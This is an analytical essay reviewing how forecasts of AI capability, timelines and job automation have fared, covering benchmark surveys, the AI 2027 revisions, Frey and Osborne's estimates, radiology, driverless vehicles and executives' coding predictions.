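Some forecasters have done much better over shorter periods. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 took part. Most had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so as a group they expected much faster progress than the average researcher did. Epoch AI analysed how their forecasts for five benchmarks turned out.

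| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software | 55% (later 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
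| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the code the system starts with scores 0 and human experts' work scores 1. The figures marked "later" include results from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

The forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI also calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it was comparing the forecast with a result of 66.3 percent. That result was later corrected to 72.6 percent, which makes the forecast nearly 13 points too low.

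The combined FrontierMath figure makes the group's forecasts look more accurate than they were, because two opposite errors nearly cancelled out. The median forecast was around 30 percent too low before o3's release and about 10 percent too high afterward. The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from a model that researchers had tested on only five of the seven problems, and a stronger model might have scored higher. Some participants had predicted scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest possible score.

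Still, these forecasters were fairly well calibrated. On each of the five benchmarks, 70 to 87 percent of their 80 percent confidence intervals contained the outcome. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. That makes sense if the two groups disagree mainly about how much benchmarks matter. This is apparently the main disagreement between Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

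The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time, although three ratings by one company are a small sample. On weapons, many participants had correctly doubted that models would invent new threats, but they hadn't expected models to give much useful help to beginners.

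### A panel that expected less

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's forecasts of AI capability have been much too low.

In late 2025 the panel predicted scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent almost as soon as the survey closed, about five years early.

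A reader of the institute's post pointed out how little data this involved. The test had 15 problems, so 33 percent means five correct answers, which is compatible with a true success rate from 12 to 62 percent. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no model had solved before. The forecast was wrong under the panel's rules, but the underlying advance was probably smaller than a jump from 7 to 33 percent suggests. Todd gives a higher best score for the end of 2025, 53 percent, presumably from a different set of problems.

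Todd joined the panel in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and says this was more bullish than most of the panel. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents had correctly predicted the 2025 figure months before Todd made his forecast. So his title's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI needs some qualification. People who followed AI closely and already expected rapid progress predicted a good deal of it, at least a year ahead, while broader panels did not.

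The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon were low too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly five to nine.

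Todd's review covers 18 months of forecasts, including his own, so it isn't an independent audit. He counts three of his formal forecasts as within his intervals and two as misses, both of which predicted much slower progress than occurred. He thinks the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, because what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18. That is fairly generous, since 18 months is three times as long as six, and a delay of that length would matter to a firm that had planned around the original date.

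### Why the forecasts were usually too low

The horizon forecasts suggest one cause. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining eight months of 2026 would mean doubling about every seven months, which is almost exactly METR's long-run trend since 2019. A four-month doubling time, closer to the recent trend, would have given about 6.4 hours. The panellists may not have reasoned this way, but their median matches a forecast that assumes the recent acceleration was over.

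Todd says he did something similar. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was defensible, because unusually good results are often followed by ones closer to average, but the faster progress continued. The experts were even more cautious about longer tasks. Their median date for an 80 percent horizon of eight hours was 2030, although the old seven-month trend would have reached it in about September 2027. The superforecasters said 2028.

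A forecast that starts from an outdated figure can be too low even when its growth rate is right. If a quantity doubles every four months and the starting figure is four months old, every later forecast will be half of what it should be. AI Digest's survey first listed the best SWE-bench Verified score as 55 percent and updated it to o3's 71.7 percent only several weeks later. Some respondents clearly reasoned from the lower number. The survey's figure for AI companies' revenue was also out of date.

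Reading an S-curve as a straight line also makes forecasts too low when scores are near the bottom. Todd admits to this mistake, which using log-odds helps to avoid. But people who know about S-curves can still misapply them. Several respondents expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach 90 percent soon because they thought the benchmark was on the steep part of its curve, but scores stopped at 81 percent. Epoch AI's analyst finds this slightly puzzling, since the models he had tested could between them solve 87 percent of the problems.

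In May 2025 the same analyst forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be clearly above 50 percent by the end of the year, which was too high. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do graduate mathematics might have scored 75 percent. He now thinks these levels reflect how hard the problems are for people and don't cleanly separate what AI can and can't do, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. He also thinks he reacted too strongly to o3, which raised the best score from 2 to about 25 percent within a month of the benchmark's release. OpenAI measured the 25 percent itself, and the highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7 percent.

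Forecasts for Cybench were low partly because many respondents thought a high cybersecurity score would attract unwelcome scrutiny, so companies would avoid publishing one. Others based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked, without extrapolating from the existing trend at all.

### Unsolved mathematics

In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading venues. Their median date for AI to solve a major unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd himself put the chance that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematical problem by December 2027 at 7 percent.

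In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. When Todd published his review on 24 October, nobody had formally validated the solution, and he expected that doing so could take several years. The Clay Institute's rules also require publication, followed by a two-year wait and general acceptance among mathematicians. If the solution holds up, the researchers' median forecast, from a survey less than two years old, was about 28 years too late. Until that is settled, scorers should leave the question open.

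A later claim might settle the matter sooner. In late November, TheZvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, and that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is far easier than reading the whole proof. A newsletter's report isn't enough to grade a forecast, so mathematicians who had no part in the work need to confirm the result first.

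The forecasts look poor even without either result, because OpenAI says its model has answered hundreds of lesser open problems. Todd thinks he missed this because he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

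### What exactly did the question ask?

The AI Impacts survey is the fourth in a series that began in 2016, so comparing it with earlier rounds shows how researchers' expectations have changed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, covers the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The table gives the year by which researchers collectively gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

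| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task was 45 years away. By 2024 it was 18 years away, which is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspiciously popular. But the dates they studied kept moving later as time passed, while this one moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024.

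The largest change in the forecasts came between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the change may reflect who answered. For the 2024 survey, it sent 19,874 invitations, received replies from about 10 percent of the recipients, and analysed 1,580 of those replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts took names from.

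The two columns are very hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the second date is 56 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) ask about what is feasible, not what firms will adopt. Perhaps "every task" brings to mind a list of separate chores, while "every occupation" brings to mind a surgeon or a head teacher. Whatever the reason, many of the researchers can't have had a settled view of when full automation would become feasible.

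Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asks some people in which year an event will have a 50 percent chance of happening, and asks others how likely it is within a given number of years. The second version tends to produce later dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, argues against reducing the answers to one median year. His own summary of the 2023 survey describes them better than a single date would, giving machines a 20 percent chance of being able to replace all human labour by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

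LEAP had a similar problem with a question about AI in 2030. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best description of what had happened. The average expert said that 23 percent would choose "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, which is a different claim. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but who expected 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23 even though she gave rapid progress no chance. Comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, pointed out the error and that the institute corrected its wording.

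Critics also thought that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less had no scenario that matched their view. One of the report's authors replied that they could choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. If panellists disagree this much about what AI can already do, their forecasts for 2030 are hard to compare.

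### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

*AI 2027* makes enough numerical forecasts to be graded in detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its forecasts for 2025 with what happened and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change that takes a year in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. By July 2026, they had more data and raised the figure to about 75 percent.

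Software benchmarks progressed much more slowly than the scenario predicted. It forecast that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5 percent. The main AI company's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Coding time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the forecasters' published curve, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their model. Readers in 2025 saw only the published curve, so 0.66 seems the fairer grade.

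The overall figure also depends on how the authors combined their results. They averaged within categories first, but a simple average of all the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and the median is 84. They were grading their own work, though they chose the lower figure. If progress continued at a constant 65 percent of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of December 2027, and at 75 percent it would arrive in late 2028. The record so far is respectable for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction, but the most extreme predictions haven't come due.

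The authors' own expectations have moved around more than the scenario's pace would suggest:

| Date of forecast | What they expected |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates; Kokotajlo gives even odds to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

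They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. A superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, is AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gave several reasons for the earlier dates. METR had revised its scale, new models had done well, and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also decided that an automated coder would need an 80 percent horizon of one year of work instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That last change brings the date forward by about six months at his new doubling time, and it rests on his judgement of one model. By August the team wanted a method that didn't require such a guess. *Q2.5 2026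 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) began extending estimates of how much AI speeds up the companies' own programmers. The new method hardly changed the dates.

The November revision was much larger, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration at the company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was now multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, about five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4 percent. They now put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

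The authors acknowledge that their model missed badly. But the new forecast depends heavily on one uncertain number. The factor of 1.7 is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8, and replacing the 2 with METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 gives factors from 1.2 to 2.4. At the low end, the model would have missed by much less, and there would be much less need for a new forecast. When the authors also assumed that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May, their model's dates moved later again. They also tried several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but many of these methods extended related data from Anthropic or had been prompted by the same report.

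METR's report came from four researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic withheld. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried about what its findings imply, agrees that the debate needs far more and far better evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. Naam's estimates for real research work also suggest a slower pace.

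New evidence should change people's minds, so large revisions aren't necessarily a sign of bad forecasting, but revisions that always go the same way are more suspicious. Someone who puts the chance of an event at 30 percent today but expects to say 50 percent next year should say 50 percent now. Every year in which AGI doesn't arrive also rules out some of the earlier possible dates, which by itself should push the median date slightly later. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers expect AI to be able to do every task has moved earlier each time, which suggests that they reacted too slowly to what they had already seen. Their date for the automation of every occupation is weaker evidence of this, because it moved later between 2016 and 2022 before moving earlier. Other forecasts haven't always moved earlier either. The *AI 2027* team moved its forecast later in 2025 and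 earlier in 2026, and the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system went from around 2031 to around 2033 during 2025.

### Can AI forecast better?

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and they have improved quickly. Metaculus runs tournaments in which forecasting bots compete with a team of professionals. Metaculus reports that 173 bots answered 297 scored questions in the round that began in January 2026. Its *FutureEval spring results* reports that the ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

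A bot's rank in Metaculus's open competitions depends on who counts as a competitor. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses, places one bot 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Metaculus Cup, in the top 3 percent. But many entrants answered only a few questions. Against the 54 people who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, 33rd place was slightly below the middle.

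The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a stronger claim, based on its own continuous test of human and AI forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes it. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the result, but its objections are specific. Some of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little more than a good database. When an earlier model, GPT-4.5, was given market forecasts, its answers correlated with them at 0.994, so it may have added almost nothing. A bot can score well by copying a good market, but this doesn't work on questions that have no market.

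Matching superforecasters is also a modest achievement in forecasting AI progress, since they gave the olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance. The tournament questions resolved within months, and most had nothing to do with AI progress. No bot has a record of forecasting AI capability several years ahead.

Bots could still fix some of the mistakes described above. They are cheap enough to revise thousands of forecasts every day, so they needn't start from figures that are several weeks old, and they can answer the same question in several wordings to check whether the answers agree. But a language model learns mostly from text written before a cut-off date. Unless it looks up recent results, its information about AI capabilities is already months out of date, which makes it an especially poor basis for a forecast when capabilities double every few months.

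## How predictions about jobs have turned out

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI systems in recent years, but people who predict how machines will affect jobs have more often overestimated the effect, and they were doing so before AI existed as a field. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that automatic machines would cause unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke".

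### The first automation scares

In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of 35 intellectuals, activists and technologists, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that computers and automatic machinery were leaving a growing number of people with no place in the labour force. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. Their evidence, according to a history of the debate in The American Interest, was that productivity had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year for three years and that unemployment had stayed high after the recession of 1958.

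Within a few years, unemployment had fallen to 3.4 percent, helped by the Vietnam War. The committee had mistaken a slow recovery for a permanent change. In 1966 a commission that Johnson had appointed rejected the idea that a transformation was imminent. It surveyed the 36 largest industries and concluded that 16 would probably see no automation in the next decade.

But The American Interest also points out that automation took a heavy toll on American industry after the recession of 1973–74, when the public debate was already over. A reader in 1969 would have judged the letter plainly wrong, but a decade later the same reader might have given it some credit for predicting the direction of the effect, though not its size. Optimistic forecasts were no more accurate. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's main scenario for 2000 was that the lower middle class would earn $82,000 to $164,000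 a year, adjusted for inflation, and work two thirds as many hours as in 1965.

Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin made a more careful forecast in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986). They used a model of how much each industry buys from the others to estimate how many workers the US economy would need in 2000. If firms adopted computers quickly, it would need over 20 million (11.7 percent) fewer workers than it would to make the same goods with older technology. The same figures imply that it would still need about 150 million workers, more than the 99 million Americans who had jobs in 1980, so this was not a forecast that total employment would fall. In 2000, only 137 million Americans had jobs, and unemployment was 4 percent.

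They forecast that clerical workers would fall from 17.8 percent of the workforce in 1978 to 11.4 percent in 2000. The actual share in 2000 was about 14 percent, although the official job categories had changed since 1978. They were right that the share would fall, but it fell more slowly than they expected.

### Where the 47 percent came from

The best-known modern estimate, from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), is that 47 percent of American jobs are at risk of automation.

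Frey and Osborne began their study, "The Future of Employment", with a workshop at Oxford. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read descriptions of occupations and judged whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks in each one, given enough data. They labelled an occupation 1 if it could and 0 if it couldn't, and kept only the 70 labels they were most confident about.

They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine ratings in a US government database. The ratings cover three kinds of work they thought would be hard to automate: handling objects in awkward places, being creative, and dealing with people. A surgeon, for example, needs far more manual dexterity than someone packing oranges. The model combines an occupation's ratings into a score and converts the score to a probability with the same S-curve that researchers fit to benchmark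 results.

Finally, they applied the model to 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs. They called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70 percent. Forty-seven percent of the jobs were in high-risk occupations, 19 percent in medium-risk ones and 33 percent in low-risk ones.

The researchers tested the model by training it on half of the 70 occupations and using it to predict the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, it ranked them correctly about 89 percent of the time. That is a good result, but it only shows the model can reproduce the researchers' opinions. If everyone at the workshop had overestimated machines in the same way, the model would have learned to overestimate them too.

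The model's estimates also sometimes contradicted the workshop's labels. According to American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94 percent chance of automation. Frey and Osborne intended the model to correct mistakes in the labels, but this means some of the 47 percent comes from jobs that their own experts thought were safe.

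### What "at risk" meant

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate. They considered only whether machines could do the jobs that existed in 2010, and left out wages, regulation, public resistance and any new work that might appear. Their time frame was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Strictly speaking, the 47 percent figure is a forecast of what machines will be able to do, with a vague deadline, so low unemployment can't prove it wrong.

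Readers could reasonably take "The Future of Employment" as a forecast of job losses. It describes high-probability occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon" and predicts that a first wave of automation will replace most workers in transport and logistics and the bulk of office support staff. These are predictions about what firms will do, and they are hard to reconcile with the disclaimers a few pages later.

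Frey and Osborne's predictions in "The Future of Employment" about what machines would be able to do have a mixed record. They expected creative and social work to resist automation for a decade or two, and gave the discovery of new mathematical principles as an example. Language models now write fluently and, according to OpenAI, have answered hundreds of open questions in mathematics. Frey and Osborne's doubts about robots handling irregular objects have held up better. They also thought that low-wage, low-skill jobs were the most exposed, but Epoch AI's review of this kind of research found that all the measures designed specifically for AI rate managers and professionals as more exposed than older measures of automation did.

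The same review found little agreement between the different measures. Most of them give no dates. They rank jobs by how easily a machine could do them, which is useful for comparing occupations but not for deciding at 20 whether to train as a paralegal. Surveys do give dates. In a 2018 survey, people at machine-learning conferences estimated that AI could already do about 20 percent of tasks and would be able to do about 60 percent in ten years. But the survey didn't define "automatable", so it will be hard to say in 2028 whether they were right.

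### From 47 percent to 9

Few occupations consist only of tasks that a machine can do, and two people with the same job title may do very different work. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) therefore estimated the risk for individual workers instead of whole occupations. They used a survey in 21 mostly rich countries that asked people what they did at work. They measured how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with these tasks in the United States, then applied the result to each worker. The estimated share of American jobs at high risk fell from Frey and Osborne's 47 percent to 9 percent, mainly because many people in supposedly high-risk occupations did things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face. In the other countries, the share ranged from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

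The gap between 47 and 9 percent makes the disagreement look bigger than it is, because both figures count only the workers whose risk is above a cut-off. Suppose half of all workers have a risk of 90 percent and the other half 20 percent. The average is 55 percent, and half of the workers are above a 70 percent cut-off. If better information about their tasks changes the two estimates to 65 and 45 percent, the average is still 55 percent, but the share of workers above the cut-off falls from 50 percent to zero.

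The lower estimate also starts from Frey and Osborne's scores, so any mistake the Oxford workshop made about what machines can do carries over into Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's result. Hyee reports that the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that published their study, later put the figure at 14 percent across its members and 10 percent for the United States.

### Counting the jobs afterwards

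The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* compared 38 broad occupations in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk occupations and by 18 percent in low-risk ones, and total employment grew in every country. Employment didn't grow more slowly in countries whose workers had faced more risk in 2012.

The ranking of occupations had some predictive value, even though the mass job losses didn't happen. If high-risk occupations had grown as fast as low-risk ones, they would have had about 11 percent more jobs in 2019. But automation may not have caused the whole difference. Routine jobs were already growing slowly before 2012, and firms could move them abroad.

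Michael Handel (2022) checked such predictions in more detail for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. He collected 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had named as threatened by robots and AI, then compared their growth from 2008 to 2018 with the Bureau's earlier projections. Employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent overall, close to the projected 7.8 percent. It also grew slightly faster than total US employment, which the Bureau had not expected.

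| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Journalists | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Ticket and reservation agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Freight and stock handlers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Fast-food and counter workers | +13.7% | +29.7% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
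| All 27 occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All US jobs | +10.1% | +6.6% |

The total was accurate, but the forecasts for individual occupations had large errors in both directions. Customer service gained 720,000 jobs, more than twice the combined losses among programmers and telemarketers. For telemarketing, the people who warned about automation were closer to the truth than the Bureau was, whatever caused the decline.

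Handel thinks the jobs that declined usually did so for other reasons. The Bureau's research attributes most of the fall in telemarketing to caller ID and do-not-call lists, and most of the decline in programmers to work moving abroad. Programmers are also a narrow category, and computing jobs as a whole grew strongly. He suggests that forecasters often mistake one task for a whole occupation. For example, document review, which software is expected to take over from lawyers, makes up only about 4 percent of the hours they bill.

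Handel's study has limits too. He treats the 47 percent as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear within 20 years, which Frey and Osborne said it was not. His employment figures also stop before language models could do much useful work. A decade or two from 2013 ends between 2023 and 2033, so his figures show that the losses hadn't started early but don't rule out later ones.

### Radiologists

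In 2016, Hinton advised that we stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. This is probably the most quoted failed prediction about AI and jobs.

The number of radiologists treating patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019, according to American Medical Association figures in Handel's study. Their share of all doctors fell from 4.55 percent in 2010 to 4.26 percent in 2019, but most of that decline came before Hinton made his prediction. A young doctor wrote in The New Republic that by 2024 the country had its largest shortage of radiologists ever, and that a few people the doctor knew had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025.

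The technology did arrive. Knowable Magazine counts about 1,400 medical devices that use AI in early 2026, about three quarters of them in radiology.

Hinton has explained his mistake twice. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he still thought he had been right about the direction and wrong only about the timing. In a June 2026 interview, which Townhall (2026) quotes at length, he gave two reasons for having been wrong:

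- When AI makes reading scans faster and cheaper, hospitals do more scans.
- He hadn't known what radiologists do. His idea of the job came from a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and spent his working life interpreting scans alone.

The second reason limits how many jobs AI could eliminate. If radiologists spend half their time reading scans and a machine takes over all of that work, each radiologist can handle twice as many patients. If the number of patients stayed the same, hospitals would need only half as many radiologists, which would still be a disaster for the profession. The number of patients would have to double to keep all the radiologists employed.

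Lower prices alone seem unlikely to do that. Suppose reading accounts for 40 percent of the cost of a scan, and AI halves the time it takes. The scan becomes 20 percent cheaper, but hospitals would have to do twice as many scans to keep every radiologist as busy with reading as before. A 20 percent price cut rarely doubles demand, and insured patients may not notice the price.

Other causes better explain why radiologists are still busy. AI has probably saved much less than half of their reading time so far. Where patients wait months for a scan, faster reading shortens the queue without any change in price. The population is also ageing, and older people need more scans. Handel mentions ageing as well as insurers' payment rules and retirements. Employment figures show that Hinton was wrong about the number of jobs, but they can't confirm his own explanation because they don't separate these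 causes.

He now predicts that AI and radiologists working together will read most scans. This forecast is much less likely to be proven wrong than his old one, partly because it could come true whether hospitals employed 40,000 radiologists or 10,000.

### Drivers

Frey and Osborne expected driving to be among the first kinds of work machines would take over. Companies were also promising this, and they usually gave a date.

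| Prediction | What had happened by the deadline |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Some people in Phoenix could take rides, with an employee at the wheel |
| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels, in large numbers, for ride services by 2021 | None; Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars within five years | People still drove nearly all of them |
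| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None; Tesla started a small service in 2025 |

Brin's prediction was vague enough that a generous grader could call it correct. The others were precise and failed clearly.

In February 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, reported giving more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Cars can therefore drive themselves, roughly a decade after Brin's forecast, but only in places that Waymo has prepared for.

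Waymo's effect on employment is still small. If a full-time driver completes two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, Waymo's cars do the work of about 5,000 drivers, while hundreds of thousands of Americans drive taxis or ride-hailing cars. But if the service kept doubling every year, it would do the work of 160,000 drivers after five years, so the current figure is a poor guide to the effect in 2031.

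Driverless trucks are further behind. In 2018 Andrew Yang, then a presidential candidate, predicted that self-driving vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work within a few years, which he said would be "enough to create riots in the street". Handel's figures show that the number of heavy truck drivers rose from 1.96 million in 2018 to 2.03 million in 2019. By 2024 there were about 2.2 million. The company Aurora began running trucks without drivers between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but within weeks it put a person back behind the wheel at the truck maker's request.

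Some of the alarm also came from overcounting the drivers at risk. Handel notes that estimates of three million threatened drivers included people who make local deliveries and sell goods along their routes. Of the 1.7 million who drove heavy trucks, some drove cement mixers, which rarely travel the long stretches of motorway that suit self-driving trucks.

AI researchers predicted later dates for trucking than the companies did. In a 2022 survey that Epoch AI describes, the median respondent thought AI would be able to do all of a truck driver's tasks within ten years. That could still happen by 2032, but the forecast is only about what is technically possible, so it could be right even if no drivers lose their jobs.

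### Ninety percent of whose code?

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months (by September 2025) and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months (by March 2026).

If he meant all the world's code, he was almost certainly wrong. Simone Daniotti and colleagues used a program that detects AI-written code to study GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They estimated that AI wrote about 30 percent of new Python functions by American contributors at the end of 2024. To reach 90 percent by September 2025, AI's share would have had to triple in nine months, at banks and government agencies as well as among enthusiasts.

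Even the companies that build AI were behind his schedule. Google said AI generated more than a quarter of its new code in October 2024, well over 30 percent in April 2025 and about half in February 2026. In October 2025, Amodei said AI was already writing 90 percent of the code inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products in May 2026. The two statements may use different definitions, and "more than 80 percent" could include 90. Still, the published figure doesn't clearly show that the prediction had come true even for Anthropic's own code, eight months after the first deadline.

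In the same figures, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits, in percent, before February 2025. A forecast that it would reach 20 percent by May 2026 would have seemed sensible then, but would have been much further from the truth than Amodei's.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to jobs. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a week, and AI then adds 900 lines that nobody would have written otherwise. AI now writes 90 percent of the code, but the programmer still writes 100 lines and also has to check the other 900. The usefulness of the extra code is a separate question about productivity.

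### Half of entry-level jobs

Amodei also predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent by May 2030.

The unemployment part of the prediction has a clear test. The US rate was 4.3 percent in January 2026, or a little over seven million people. Ten percent would be about 17 million, so nearly ten million more people would have to be looking for work by the deadline. Recessions have raised unemployment that fast before. If a financial crisis pushed the rate to 10 percent in 2029, the predicted figure would be correct even though AI might not have caused the increase.

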